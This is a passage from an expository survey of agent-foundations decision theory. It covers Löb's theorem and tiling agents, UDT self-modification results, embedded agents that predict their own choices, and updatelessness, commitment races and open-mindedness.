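Suppose the proposed act is to hand over to a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, fallback *f′* and formal system *T′*. The agent can approve the handover by proving two claims. The first is that handing over and then always using *f′* would be at least as good as the agent's own fallback. This depends on the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent can prove it. The second is that after any observation *o′*, the successor's act will be at least as good as *f′*(*o′*).

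To prove the claim about the successor's acts, the agent can try to repeat its designer's argument. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will either use its fallback or do something that *T′* proves to be at least as good. If the successor uses its fallback, there is nothing more to show. Otherwise, the agent has to get from "*T′* proves that this act is at least as good" to "this act is at least as good". It therefore needs the rule

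$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

where □ means "provable in *T′*" and *φ* is the claim about the act. Because the agent doesn't know which act the successor will choose, it needs the rule for every act and every observation.

### The Löbian obstacle

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the obvious design, in which the successor uses the agent's own system (*T′* = *T*). According to Löb's theorem, if *T* includes basic arithmetic and proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*", then *T* already proves *φ*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't prove that its own proofs about a question are reliable unless it can already prove the answer.

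The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*". Add the axiom "*φ* is false" to *T*.
2. The enlarged system proves that *T* does not prove *φ*.
3. If *T* does not prove *φ*, adding "*φ* is false" to *T* causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
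4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent. "*φ* is false" therefore contradicts *T*, which means that *T* proves *φ*.

In the handover, *φ* is the claim that a given act is at least as good as the successor's fallback. If *T* contained the rule for every act and observation, *T* would prove that every act is at least as good as the fallback after every observation. The fallback would then be the worst possible policy, which is false of any sensible fallback. If *T* contained the rule for all statements, including "0 = 1", it would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

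Suppose the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. ZFC doesn't contain the rule, so the proof fails and the agent can't approve the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. It blocks even obviously harmless rewrites. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, keeping the same code counts as handing over to an identical successor, so the agent can't use this argument to justify that either.

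The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added rule that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and let *T*₂ be *T*₁ with the same rule about *T*₁. The table shows three generations, starting with *T*₂.

| Generation | System it uses | Rule it can use to approve a successor | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *T*₂ | Whatever *T*₁ proves is true | One that uses *T*₁ |
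| Second | *T*₁ | Whatever *T*₀ proves is true | One that uses *T*₀ |
| Third | *T*₀ | None | None, by this argument |

Each generation may be much better than the last at finding proofs, and its predecessor doesn't have to foresee which ones it will find. But each accepts fewer proofs than the one before. The third generation could be the cleverest and still be unable to approve a fourth. An agent that starts with *T*₇ can rewrite itself seven times.

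Gödel machines face the same obstacle, since Fallenstein and Soares describe them as agents whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. This fallback also creates a second difficulty, because the machine has to prove that a rewrite is *better* than staying as it is, but it can't prove that its own system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the machine could do very well by luck if it stayed as it is, by later accepting a faulty proof in favour of the best possible policy. Since it can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

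### An agent that always leaves the job for later

Fallenstein and Soares show the danger of simply giving the agent more confidence in its successor's reasoning. Their example is an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it's fine to wait. At the next step it reasons the same way, so it never presses the button. Yudkowsky calls this the procrastination paradox.

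An agent can turn this reasoning into a formal proof if it uses the same system as its successor, with the rule that whatever that system proves is true. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't justify waiting, so it presses the button by default. Here the Löbian obstacle therefore protects the agent from endless delay. Any way around the obstacle has to let the agent approve good successors without letting it approve such delay.

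### Ways round the obstacle

The descending systems come from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft on tiling agents, which are agents that build successors like themselves. In these systems, the agent loses some of its power to prove things at every rewrite. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two other constructions from the draft, each an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and their power to prove things never falls below a fixed level.

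Benja Fallenstein then found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each proves that the next is right about one class of statements. These have the form "for every number *n*, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form if the environment is computable, because a computer could check it for each moment. An agent that uses such a sequence can approve an unlimited series of rewrites.

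Fallenstein and Soares extend this to agents that maximise utility, provided that later utility counts for less and the total has a limit. Such an agent must compare two infinite sums. It can do this by proving that, for any two cut-off times, the new policy's utility up to one of them, plus the most it could gain afterwards, is at least the fallback's utility up to the other. A computer can check each pair of times, so the statement belongs to the trusted class. The agent gives up trust in its successor's proofs that something will *eventually* happen. No finite check could refute "someone will eventually press the button", so that claim is outside the class and the argument for delay fails.

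*Paradoxes of rational agency* instead adds a predicate meaning "assertible" to the formal system. A sound system with this predicate can, in effect, verify its own soundness by proving that its theorems are assertible. But it can't in general infer that an assertible statement is true, or Löb's theorem would apply again. The agent therefore has to be willing to act on a proof that a statement is assertible, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof that it is true.

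*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents a logic for agents that have true knowledge and consistent beliefs but don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in this logic. The model suits people better than it suits proof-based programs, because an ordinary formal system that proves a statement can also prove that it has done so, and a program that can read its own code has the same ability.

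An agent could also give up proof and rely on probability. Hibbard prefers agents that calculate expected utility this way, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that logical certainty is an illusion. An agent that proves things about its environment still has to assume prior probabilities about it, so its conclusions are no more reliable than statistical ones. This is a fair objection to proofs about the physical world. Fallenstein and Soares accept that logic is poorly suited to that task, but they think it is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code. They add that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to avoid the obstacle, but it allowed the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

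Some recent self-improving programs rely on tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. Such agents usually build on the versions that score best on programming benchmarks, but a high score doesn't reliably predict how much a version's later modifications will improve it. The Huxley-Gödel machine therefore evaluates a version partly by how well its descendants perform. It lacks the guarantee that Schmidhuber's proofs would have provided, because past tests can't show how a successor will behave in untested situations.

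### Which versions of UDT preserve themselves

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that any probabilistic agent would preserve itself. Demski and colleagues try to show this for agents that maximise expected utility.

Demski and colleagues define trust as a relation between agent-moments, which are agents at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Whether it trusts the other can depend on which modifications are available. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier moments trust its later moments with respect to modifications that could remove those properties. Tiling is therefore closely related to self-recommendation. The definition of trust also applies between different agents, such as when a person decides whether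 to trust an AI system, though Demski and colleagues say their theorems are still far from giving practical advice about such cases.

Their results concern two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). Wei Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one act at a time. After observing *o*, it picks

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_a E[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a]$$

where the expectation comes from the agent's prior. The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once.

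Dai changed the theory because an agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button, then forgets doing so and has to choose again, knowing that it is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let *p* be its credence that it presses green the other time. Green is worth $10*p* and red is worth $5(1 − *p*), so an agent using UDT 1.0 presses red if *p* is below one third. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and presses green both times.

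For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. If the first policy has a robot take a soldering iron to its own circuits, the second has the robot pretend to do so and then act as the altered robot would have. The two policies have the same expected utility, so an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

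Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later choice. Such an agent violates the Vingean principle, and no real agent could do the calculation. UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it leaves later choices open, but it doesn't always tile. An agent that expected to press red the second time could do better by forcing itself to press green both times. The theorems about UDT 1.0 therefore need assumptions that rule out such failures.

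| Version | Main assumptions | How the agent comes to trust its later choices |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | Only outward behaviour matters | It makes all its choices at once |
| UDT 1.0, simpler theorem | Only outward behaviour matters, and any policy at least as good overall is also at least as good act by act | The assumptions largely guarantee that its choices are good |
| UDT 1.0, fuller theorem | The agent knows its decision rule, and four further assumptions hold | It reasons about the rule without knowing which acts the rule will select |

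In the fuller theorem, a self-modification can fix only one later act, and can't force the agent to modify itself again. Suppose that the agent can now force itself to do *b* later. Let *â* be the act of only pretending to make this change. The proof has the form

$$E[u \mid \text{force } b] = E[u \mid \hat a, b] \le \max_{a,\,b'} E[u \mid a, b'] \le \max_a E[u \mid a, \text{best later act}] = \max_a E[u \mid a]$$

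where *a* ranges over acts that involve no self-modification. The first step is a fairness assumption, that forcing *b* is worth as much as pretending to force it and then doing *b* anyway. The next step holds because no pair of acts can beat the best pair. The agent then has to expect at least as much from "I will later do whatever is best" as from the best pair of acts spelled out in full. Demski and colleagues call this "faith in joint argmax". For the final step, the act that UDT 1.0 would choose later must also be the one that belongs to the best pair. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so being told that it will do so adds nothing, and it has no reason to force its later choice.

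This agent trusts a rule whose choices it can't predict, but it must either know in advance how good the chosen act will be or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. In the proof, the agent also forms expectations about its own expectations, which can lead back to paradoxes of self-reference.

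### Agents that haven't finished thinking

A more realistic agent would be uncertain about the results of calculations it hasn't had time to do. Demski and colleagues hope to model such agents with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents of this kind. But UDT has a particular difficulty here because it acts on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor that has done very little computation can believe almost anything.

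Demski and colleagues want the agent to ignore its later thinking only when it has a reason to. They illustrate this with a version of Counterfactual Mugging in which the coin is biased and every degree of bias is equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. The predictor asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. If she bases the payment on what the agent would do after those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay when the chance of heads is below 10/11. If she instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, its best policy is to pay whatever the practice tosses show. The agent should therefore update on the tosses exactly when the predictor does. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a suitable form of logical induction would let a UDT agent treat its own further thinking in the same way, but they haven't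 proved it.

An unrefereed manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the most demanding assumption by allowing the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by up to *ε*. It shows that a self-modification can then look at most *ε* better than the best alternative. If the agent faces the same choice many times and learns from the results, its average error tends to zero.

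This requires either extra assumptions about how the agent's choices are related or a commitment to keep exploring, which means continuing to try every combination of acts, but less and less often. Exploration blocked an earlier argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* because an agent that explores doesn't always take the best act. In the newer manuscript, exploration becomes too rare to affect the average over many rounds. But such an average offers little protection against a single rewrite that the agent can't undo. Each self-modification can also still determine only one later act.

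Demski has also tried to strengthen the theorems by letting different instances of UDT communicate. In notes he posted online as abramdemski (2025), he writes that his first proof sketch was incorrect and that he restarted the formal version several times. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, he has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory. He now studies agents that do update. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

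### Agents that predict their own future choices

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, removes limits on computing power and asks whether an agent can plan well while treating its future acts as something to predict. His agent uses action-evidential decision theory and forecasts its later acts as it forecasts everything else. The Joint AIXI agent that he studied with Hutter works the same way, but its hypotheses are too simple to include an agent as complex as itself. Wyeth therefore gives the new agent a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the same oracle. It sometimes answers at random to avoid paradox. With the oracle, the agent can learn hypotheses that include its own behaviour.

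Such an agent doesn't assume it will control its later actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its memory and make it misbehave. An ordinary AIXI agent would keep returning to these rooms, planning each time to behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn that it misbehaves in these rooms and avoid them.

The same caution can make it miss opportunities. In an example called Sink or Swim, the agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, staying put is worth 9 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that plans its whole route jumps in and swims. Wyeth's agent jumps only if it is more than 90% confident that it would then choose to swim, so it may never jump and learn which it would choose.

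If the agent's beliefs exactly matched its real environment and its own decision rule after every possible history, its step-by-step choices would be optimal. It would choose well at the last step, foresee this at the step before, and so on back to the start. Wyeth also stated a theorem that the agent would do almost as well as an optimal planner if it gave a high enough probability to the hypothesis that it will go on following its own rule in the real environment. But he later added a note that the proof is broken, because the agent can undervalue acts that its own rule wouldn't choose. He thinks a special kind of oracle might fix this problem, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

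Sink or Swim shows how near-certainty can fail. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that it follows its own rule, and the rule currently has it stay on the island. To evaluate jumping, it must suppose that it jumps, which contradicts the hypothesis it is 99% confident in. Its forecast of what it would do in the water then depends entirely on the remaining 1%, the possibility that it doesn't follow its rule, and in that case it may expect to sink. So it stays on the island, as predicted, even though it would have swum if it had jumped.

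## Why adopting and acting are hard to tell apart

Wyeth's agent has to forecast its own later choices because it is part of the world it plans in. Such an agent can also change how it decides, by the same means it uses to change anything else. Demski and Garrabrant contrast these agents with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. No sequence of button presses changes how he thinks. For him, choosing a way of playing is clearly different from making a move, because only the move happens inside the game.

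### Rewriting oneself as an ordinary act

Suppose a CDT robot is due to face Newcomb's predictor tomorrow. Tonight the predictor will scan whichever machine will face it. Before the scan, the robot could edit its own code so that it takes one box, build a one-boxing robot to go in its place and shut itself down, or leave its code as it is. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the robot cares only about how much money comes out of the boxes, editing has an expected value of $990,000. Building the second robot is worth the same, minus the cost of parts, and leaving the code alone is worth $11,000.

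The robot gets all three figures from the usual formula for expected utility. Under both CDT and EDT, the formula applies in the same way whether the act changes the robot doing the calculation or another machine. A robot might value its own survival and so prefer editing to replacement, but that preference is part of its goals, not its decision theory. Leaving the code alone also produces a successor, a robot with the old code. In Everitt and colleagues' models, every action explicitly specifies the next policy.

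CDT treats the act being chosen differently from its effects. When the robot considers the edit tonight, its calculation lets everything the edit would cause vary, including tomorrow's choice of boxes. When the edited robot reaches the boxes, a CDT calculation would start from that choice and hold the prediction fixed. The same movement of a robot arm is an effect in tonight's calculation and the act in tomorrow's. So CDT distinguishes what an agent does now from what happens later, and it would draw the same distinction if the later agent were a different machine or a human employee.

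This makes it hard to say which agents are a CDT agent's offspring. Some people expect opponents in the Ultimatum Game to hold out for $9 against a CDT agent and whatever it turns itself into. If its offspring are all the agents whose existence it affected, they include nearly everyone who came later, and even if they are only the agents it made on purpose, they include any AI system with a causal decision theorist among its designers. An opponent who used either test would have to hold out against almost everybody. The threat is more plausible if the opponent ignores ancestry and holds out against any agent that she predicts will give in.

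### What an agent can choose

An agent in Newcomb's problem may seem to have options besides taking one box or both, such as intending to take one box, or becoming a one-boxer and letting the act follow. A causal decision theorist who faces her twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma might wish she were a cooperator but see no way to become one without damaging her ability to follow the argument for defecting. A critic of her theory can ask why she doesn't just cooperate.

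In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) asks what belongs on an agent's list of options. Suppose someone finds a blueberry but thinks it might be a poisonous tutsan berry. If her list includes "eat a blueberry", that option looks safe, because nobody who eats a blueberry gets tutsan poisoning. She could then conclude that she should eat the berry even if she is almost sure it is poisonous. An option therefore shouldn't include anything the agent is unsure of. Schwarz thinks even "raise my arms" includes too much. It entails that the agent isn't paralysed, so someone who dreads paralysis would seem to have a reason to raise her arms.

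"Become a one-boxer" has the same fault, because it assumes that the attempt succeeds. Suppose a woman hears of the predictor in time and could resolve to take one box, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that she would keep the resolution. If the predictor is 99% accurate about what she ends up doing, resolving is worth

$$0.1 \times \$990{,}000 + 0.9 \times \$11{,}000 = \$108{,}900$$

which is $97,900 more than not resolving. If she put "become a one-boxer" on her list, she would value it at $990,000 and might pay far too much for the attempt.

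Describing an option as "being a one-boxer" is also misleading after the prediction has been made. Schwarz imagines someone who is rewarded for closing her eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. If she decides to keep them open, they would most likely close by accident if they closed at all, so "close my eyes" looks like a good option. But she can't choose to close them unintentionally. Similarly, if a woman in front of the boxes supposes that she is a one-boxer, she has most likely been one for years, so the million is probably there. But no decision she makes now would cause her to have been one for years.

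Some philosophers avoid these problems by treating intentions or decisions as the options, and Schwarz agrees that people can have reasons to make a decision apart from the act it leads to. Someone anxious about a choice may make a decision just to stop worrying. But Schwarz finds that intentions are also uncertain, and too coarse to serve as options. A marksman aiming at a distant target controls his joints in thousands of slightly different ways without a separate intention for each.

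Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot's decision module sends a motor command, and the robot learns from experience what tends to follow, such as moving left 80% of the time and staying put otherwise. If the floor becomes slippery, it revises these probabilities. Schwarz suggests that people also choose among inner control states. The agent's probability function identifies each state only by a label that doesn't describe what the state is or does.

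On this account, the agent's options are control states, and they are not described as "become a one-boxer" or "intend to take one box." A control state may move the agent's hand, leave behind a lasting resolution, or both, and the agent has to forecast which. Adopting and acting are then two kinds of effect that a single choice can have. A CDT agent in front of the boxes will still want the state that leads it to take both, because no control state available at that point affects the prediction.

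A defender of FDT could object that this account assumes a causal view from the start. Schwarz says that an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and he suggests excluding readings on which the past would have been different if the agent now decided differently. An FDT agent wants to consider those differences. In his review of FDT, Schwarz wonders why its agents don't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", an ordinary claim that might be true or false, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have them suppose a mathematical falsehood. That change would make FDT easier to state, but a two-boxer would still deny that an agent can now bring about everything this supposition implies.

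Schmied's version of Bomb left open whether a committed agent still chooses, and the account of options does help with this question. Schwarz counts a decision as available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. A successor that would take one box whatever the boxes held is only executing its program. But an FDT agent would take both boxes if the smaller prize were a billion dollars, so it is still choosing when it takes one.

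### Choosing a theory by means of a theory

An agent that chooses a decision theory must already have some procedure for choosing. To judge whether that procedure is right, it needs another procedure, and so on. This regress doesn't stop anyone from acting, since every agent starts with some procedure. But the agent's choice can depend on which procedure it starts with. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor has already scanned the agent, a CDT agent chooses a procedure that takes both boxes, while an FDT agent chooses a procedure that takes only one box.

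This dependence doesn't matter when every theory under consideration would choose the same procedure. For example, CDT, EDT and FDT all favour a one-boxing procedure if the predictor will scan the agent after the agent chooses the procedure. The regress also stops if the starting theory recommends itself, because asking again gives the same answer. Ordinary expected utility theory recommends itself in Pettigrew's setting. However, the rule of choosing alphabetically also recommends itself against CDT and EDT, so a bad theory can also stop the regress.

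If a theory recommends adopting a rival, the rival may recommend a further change. An agent that squares probabilities prefers an exponent of 2.1 for Pettigrew's single bet, but its successor might not keep 2.1. The agent can prevent further changes by including a rule about later rewrites in its first rewrite, as the CDT agent at t=1 had to do. The final procedure then still reflects the agent's original theory.

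Beliefs raise the same problem. In a dialogue in Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), a critic claims that an agent must trust its own prior, since that is the most accurate description of the world it can give. Demski answers that this holds only when the agent can write down the alternative beliefs in full. For example, Alice can expect Bob's beliefs to be more accurate than hers if he has seen more of the evidence, even though she doesn't know what his beliefs are. So an agent can conclude from its own starting point that it should defer to something else.

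The critic replies that Alice can treat Bob's beliefs as evidence when she learns them, and never needs to change her prior. Demski objects that she would first have to consider every way his beliefs might turn out, and her mind may be too small for that. He also imagines designers of an AI system who have narrowed the prior that people really have down to two candidates. The designers can't tell which is right, but the system could. If giving the two equal weight forever would be catastrophic according to one of them, the designers should want the system to find out which is right and use it. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

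### A small agent that chooses a larger agent's program

Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, has argued that choosing a successor and being updateless are the same thing for an agent that gains computing power over time. His argument starts from a difficulty for UDT. A UDT agent picks its policy without using what it has observed, but some of what an agent learns comes from calculation. Even if nobody tells it the millionth digit of π, it might work out the digit while looking for the best policy. The argument then goes as follows:

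1. To keep such facts out, give the part of the agent that picks the policy only a small amount of computing power. Any result that it can't reach counts as an observation.
2. A policy then assigns an act to each way the harder calculations might turn out.
3. A single program can do the same job, by carrying out the harder calculations and then producing the act. Conversely, any program can be treated as a policy that copies the result of one calculation.
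4. So an agent that is updateless about calculation is a small agent choosing which program to run once it has more power.
5. An agent that can rewrite itself and expects more power later makes exactly this choice when it picks its successor.

Suppose a predictor plays Counterfactual Mugging with a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. An agent with little computing power that gives odd and even equal weight will choose a program that pays, just as a UDT agent pays after the coin toss. Later, with more computing power, the agent works out that the digit is odd and pays anyway. We can describe the same program as keeping a commitment the agent's predecessor made or as being updateless about the digit.

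The argument doesn't specify how the small agent chooses. If it uses CDT, the later agent is both Son-of-CDT and an updateless version of CDT, and the same holds for EDT or any other theory. The small agent's main decision is which program to commit to, so Schmied's division between a theory of decisions and a theory of commitments would be hard to maintain for it.

A follow-up, *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, compares the small agent to a person designing a powerful AI system. Each has control at first because it does the designing, but may find that control hard to keep. An agent that is updateless only about ordinary observations can write a simple policy that it understands, but one that is updateless about calculation has to hand control to a program that will know more than it does. It therefore faces the same problem of trust as an agent approving a smarter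 successor.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses an early stage of a logical inductor to choose a policy for a later stage. This helps in Agent Simulates Predictor, a puzzle in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. A powerful agent can calculate the prediction, treat it as settled, and take both boxes. If the predictor can foresee this by general reasoning, she leaves the closed box empty. At an early stage, the agent can't yet calculate the prediction, so it can still regard the prediction as correlated with its choice, and it picks a policy of taking one box.

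*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether a powerful reasoner can treat a mathematical fact as open. Suppose the relevant digit of π is 1, and the predictor pays the agent if it would have paid her had the digit been 0. To find out, she has to tamper with the agent's calculations so that the digit comes out as 0. One agent might work out the digit in such obscure ways that the tampering misses them. It would remain sure the digit was 1, so a policy of paying on 0 would seem to cost it nothing, and she would see it pay. Another agent, whose calculations she did change, would believe the digit was 0 and refuse. She would therefore reward only the first agent, because of how the two do arithmetic. The essay considers this unfair and concludes that such problems are really about influencing the predictor's calculation rather than caring what happens in mathematically impossible worlds.

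### Whether to trust the choice of successor

Garrabrant had complained that Son-of-X, the successor that an agent X would choose, is opaque and poorly motivated. We usually understand X better than its successor, and our reasons for liking X may not apply to the successor. Paul Christiano replied in a comment that if we trust X's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and that if we don't trust them, we are in trouble anyway. He agreed that a theorist should find this unsatisfying, but he didn't see why it should make X a bad thing to build. He also thought that starting with a poor decision theory mattered less than other problems in making AI systems safe.

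The reply works for losses that X can still prevent when it first runs. It works less well for losses already settled by then. A designer who fears Retro Blackmail can therefore trust a CDT agent to choose well by its own standard and still have reason to build a different kind of agent.

Vladimir Nesov's objection concerns those earlier losses. If an agent has already stopped caring about possibilities outside the future of the rewrite, its successor won't care about them either. Nesov concludes that the agent has to care about them from the start.

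This limits Garrabrant's claim without refuting it. If the small agent uses CDT, then both Son-of-CDT and updateless CDT ignore predictions that no rewrite could affect, as MacDermott and colleagues' graphs also imply. Being updateless from some moment on is equivalent to choosing a successor at that moment. A designer still has to decide which theory the small agent should use.

Nesov would also let instances of an agent share a fixed definition of their values but use different decision procedures, and cooperate as unrelated agents would. Wei Dai asked how he knew such cooperation was possible, and Nesov admitted he was "utterly confused" about how to define values in this way.

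### When to commit

There may be no good amount of computing power to give Garrabrant's small agent. Dai, who had proposed a similar theory in 2011, pointed out that an agent that thinks too little before choosing may have very inaccurate beliefs about mathematics and make a terrible choice. If it thinks too much, it will have updated on facts that it would have done better not to take into account when bargaining with agents it can't communicate with.

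Garrabrant also worried about a race between AI developers. Each would have an incentive to give its system less time to think than would otherwise be best, so that it could commit before the others and avoid learning about their commitments. He planned to leave the amount of thinking as an adjustable setting and prove that high enough settings work well on sufficiently distant problems. He acknowledged that this would not settle which setting to choose.

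Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the conflict is unavoidable in general. He uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. If a driver waits to see what her opponent does, and swerves if he dares, she gives him a reason to dare. If she instead commits to daring whatever he does, he might swerve. Even thinking about what he is likely to do can weaken her position, because she may decide to swerve as a result.

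Suppose a driver who waits will end up swerving and lose 1 point, a driver who crashes loses 10, and a driver who dares loses nothing if her opponent swerves. Committing to dare looks better whenever the driver thinks the chance that her opponent has also committed is below 10%. Two drivers who each put the chance at 5% will therefore both commit and crash.

An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. Soto thinks an agent's prior determines how much it should let new information affect its actions, and that no rule settles this for all agents. Even very advanced systems may therefore differ in how much they do so, and come into conflict. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and easily avoid such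 conflicts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid learning, because it responds to each piece of information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn, and said that describing agents as scared of information was a simplification. But the agent still has to judge beforehand which acts should depend on what it learns, and agents with different priors may judge this in ways that lead to conflict. Yudkowsky's point removes the worry for a single agent that trusts its prior, but it doesn't explain how two agents can avoid both daring.

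In some problems, an agent can tell which facts it should update on. In a version of Counterfactual Mugging from *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the predictor looks at a random bit. If it is 0, she asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, she pays the agent $2, but only if the agent would have paid on 0. The agent can first look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the predictor's bit 75% of the time. The table gives the average payoff of each policy for each assumption the predictor might make about the auxiliary bit when she works out whether the agent would have paid.

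| When asked for $1, the agent | Predictor uses the real auxiliary bit | Predictor always assumes it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pays only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pays only if the auxiliary bit is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never pays | $0 | $0 |

If the predictor uses the real auxiliary bit, the agent can look at it, update, and then choose a policy about the main bit. If the predictor always assumes the auxiliary bit is 0, an agent that updates first will refuse in both cases and gain nothing, so it would have to choose its whole policy before looking. The essay's advice is to update on whatever stays the same in the predictor's calculation, then choose a policy for the rest. Demski and colleagues' agent with the practice tosses follows the same rule. The rule is harder to use in Chicken, because what each driver learns about the other may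 affect what the other does.

### Possibilities nobody had thought of

An agent that commits early may also fail to think of an important possibility at all, rather than just giving it a low probability. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) calls an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its plan after discovering a new possibility. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had if it had been aware of the possibility from the start, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent changes the prior itself and still judges whole policies by the revised prior.

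Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first, with the payoffs used above. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that Alice would dare whatever he did, so she plans always to dare. It doesn't occur to her that he might be crazy and dare regardless until she sees him dare.

If Alice now thinks her prior for a crazy predictor should have been *p*, the policy of always daring has an expected payoff of −10*p*, and that of swerving when he dares has a payoff of −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if *p* is above 1/10 and otherwise keeps to her plan. The table gives the payoffs for *p* = 1/2.

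| Alice | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average by her revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice does worse against the normal predictor if she is open-minded, because he can exploit her. He foresees that seeing him dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares. Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness that prevents this by having Alice return to her old plan whenever revising it would make her exploitable. She would then always dare, and crash into crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version because it does better according to the prior that Alice now endorses.

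A commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that an open-minded agent like Alice gives up no expected value when judged by the prior she thinks she should have had. The objection holds under her original prior, but she now thinks this prior left out something important.

Demski wants open-mindedness to cover more than new possibilities. Suppose the predictor in Counterfactual Mugging comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. A UDT agent pays every time, so after 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a result that never happened. Demski also imagines an agent whose prior gave a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards who reward agents for having updateful policies on Earth. If the reward is worth more than the $4,950 average gain from paying, the agent should refuse to pay a one-off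 counterfactual mugger on Earth, even after it is certain that it isn't among lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior will contain many such worlds. Demski therefore considers requiring the agent to eventually update on each fact, though he doesn't fully endorse this requirement.

The critic in Demski's dialogue answers that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would not rewrite themselves, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably do so because of its ignorance. He and his colleagues published results in 2025 that partly fill this gap, but only under strong assumptions.

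Macé and colleagues likewise expect that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded. They think it would need at least one of three reasons: staying open might take too much computing power, it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or others might respond better to a closed mind. Alice has the third reason if she expects to meet a normal predictor. But if she closes her mind before thinking of crazy predictors, she can't take into account the possibility that would have made her stay open.
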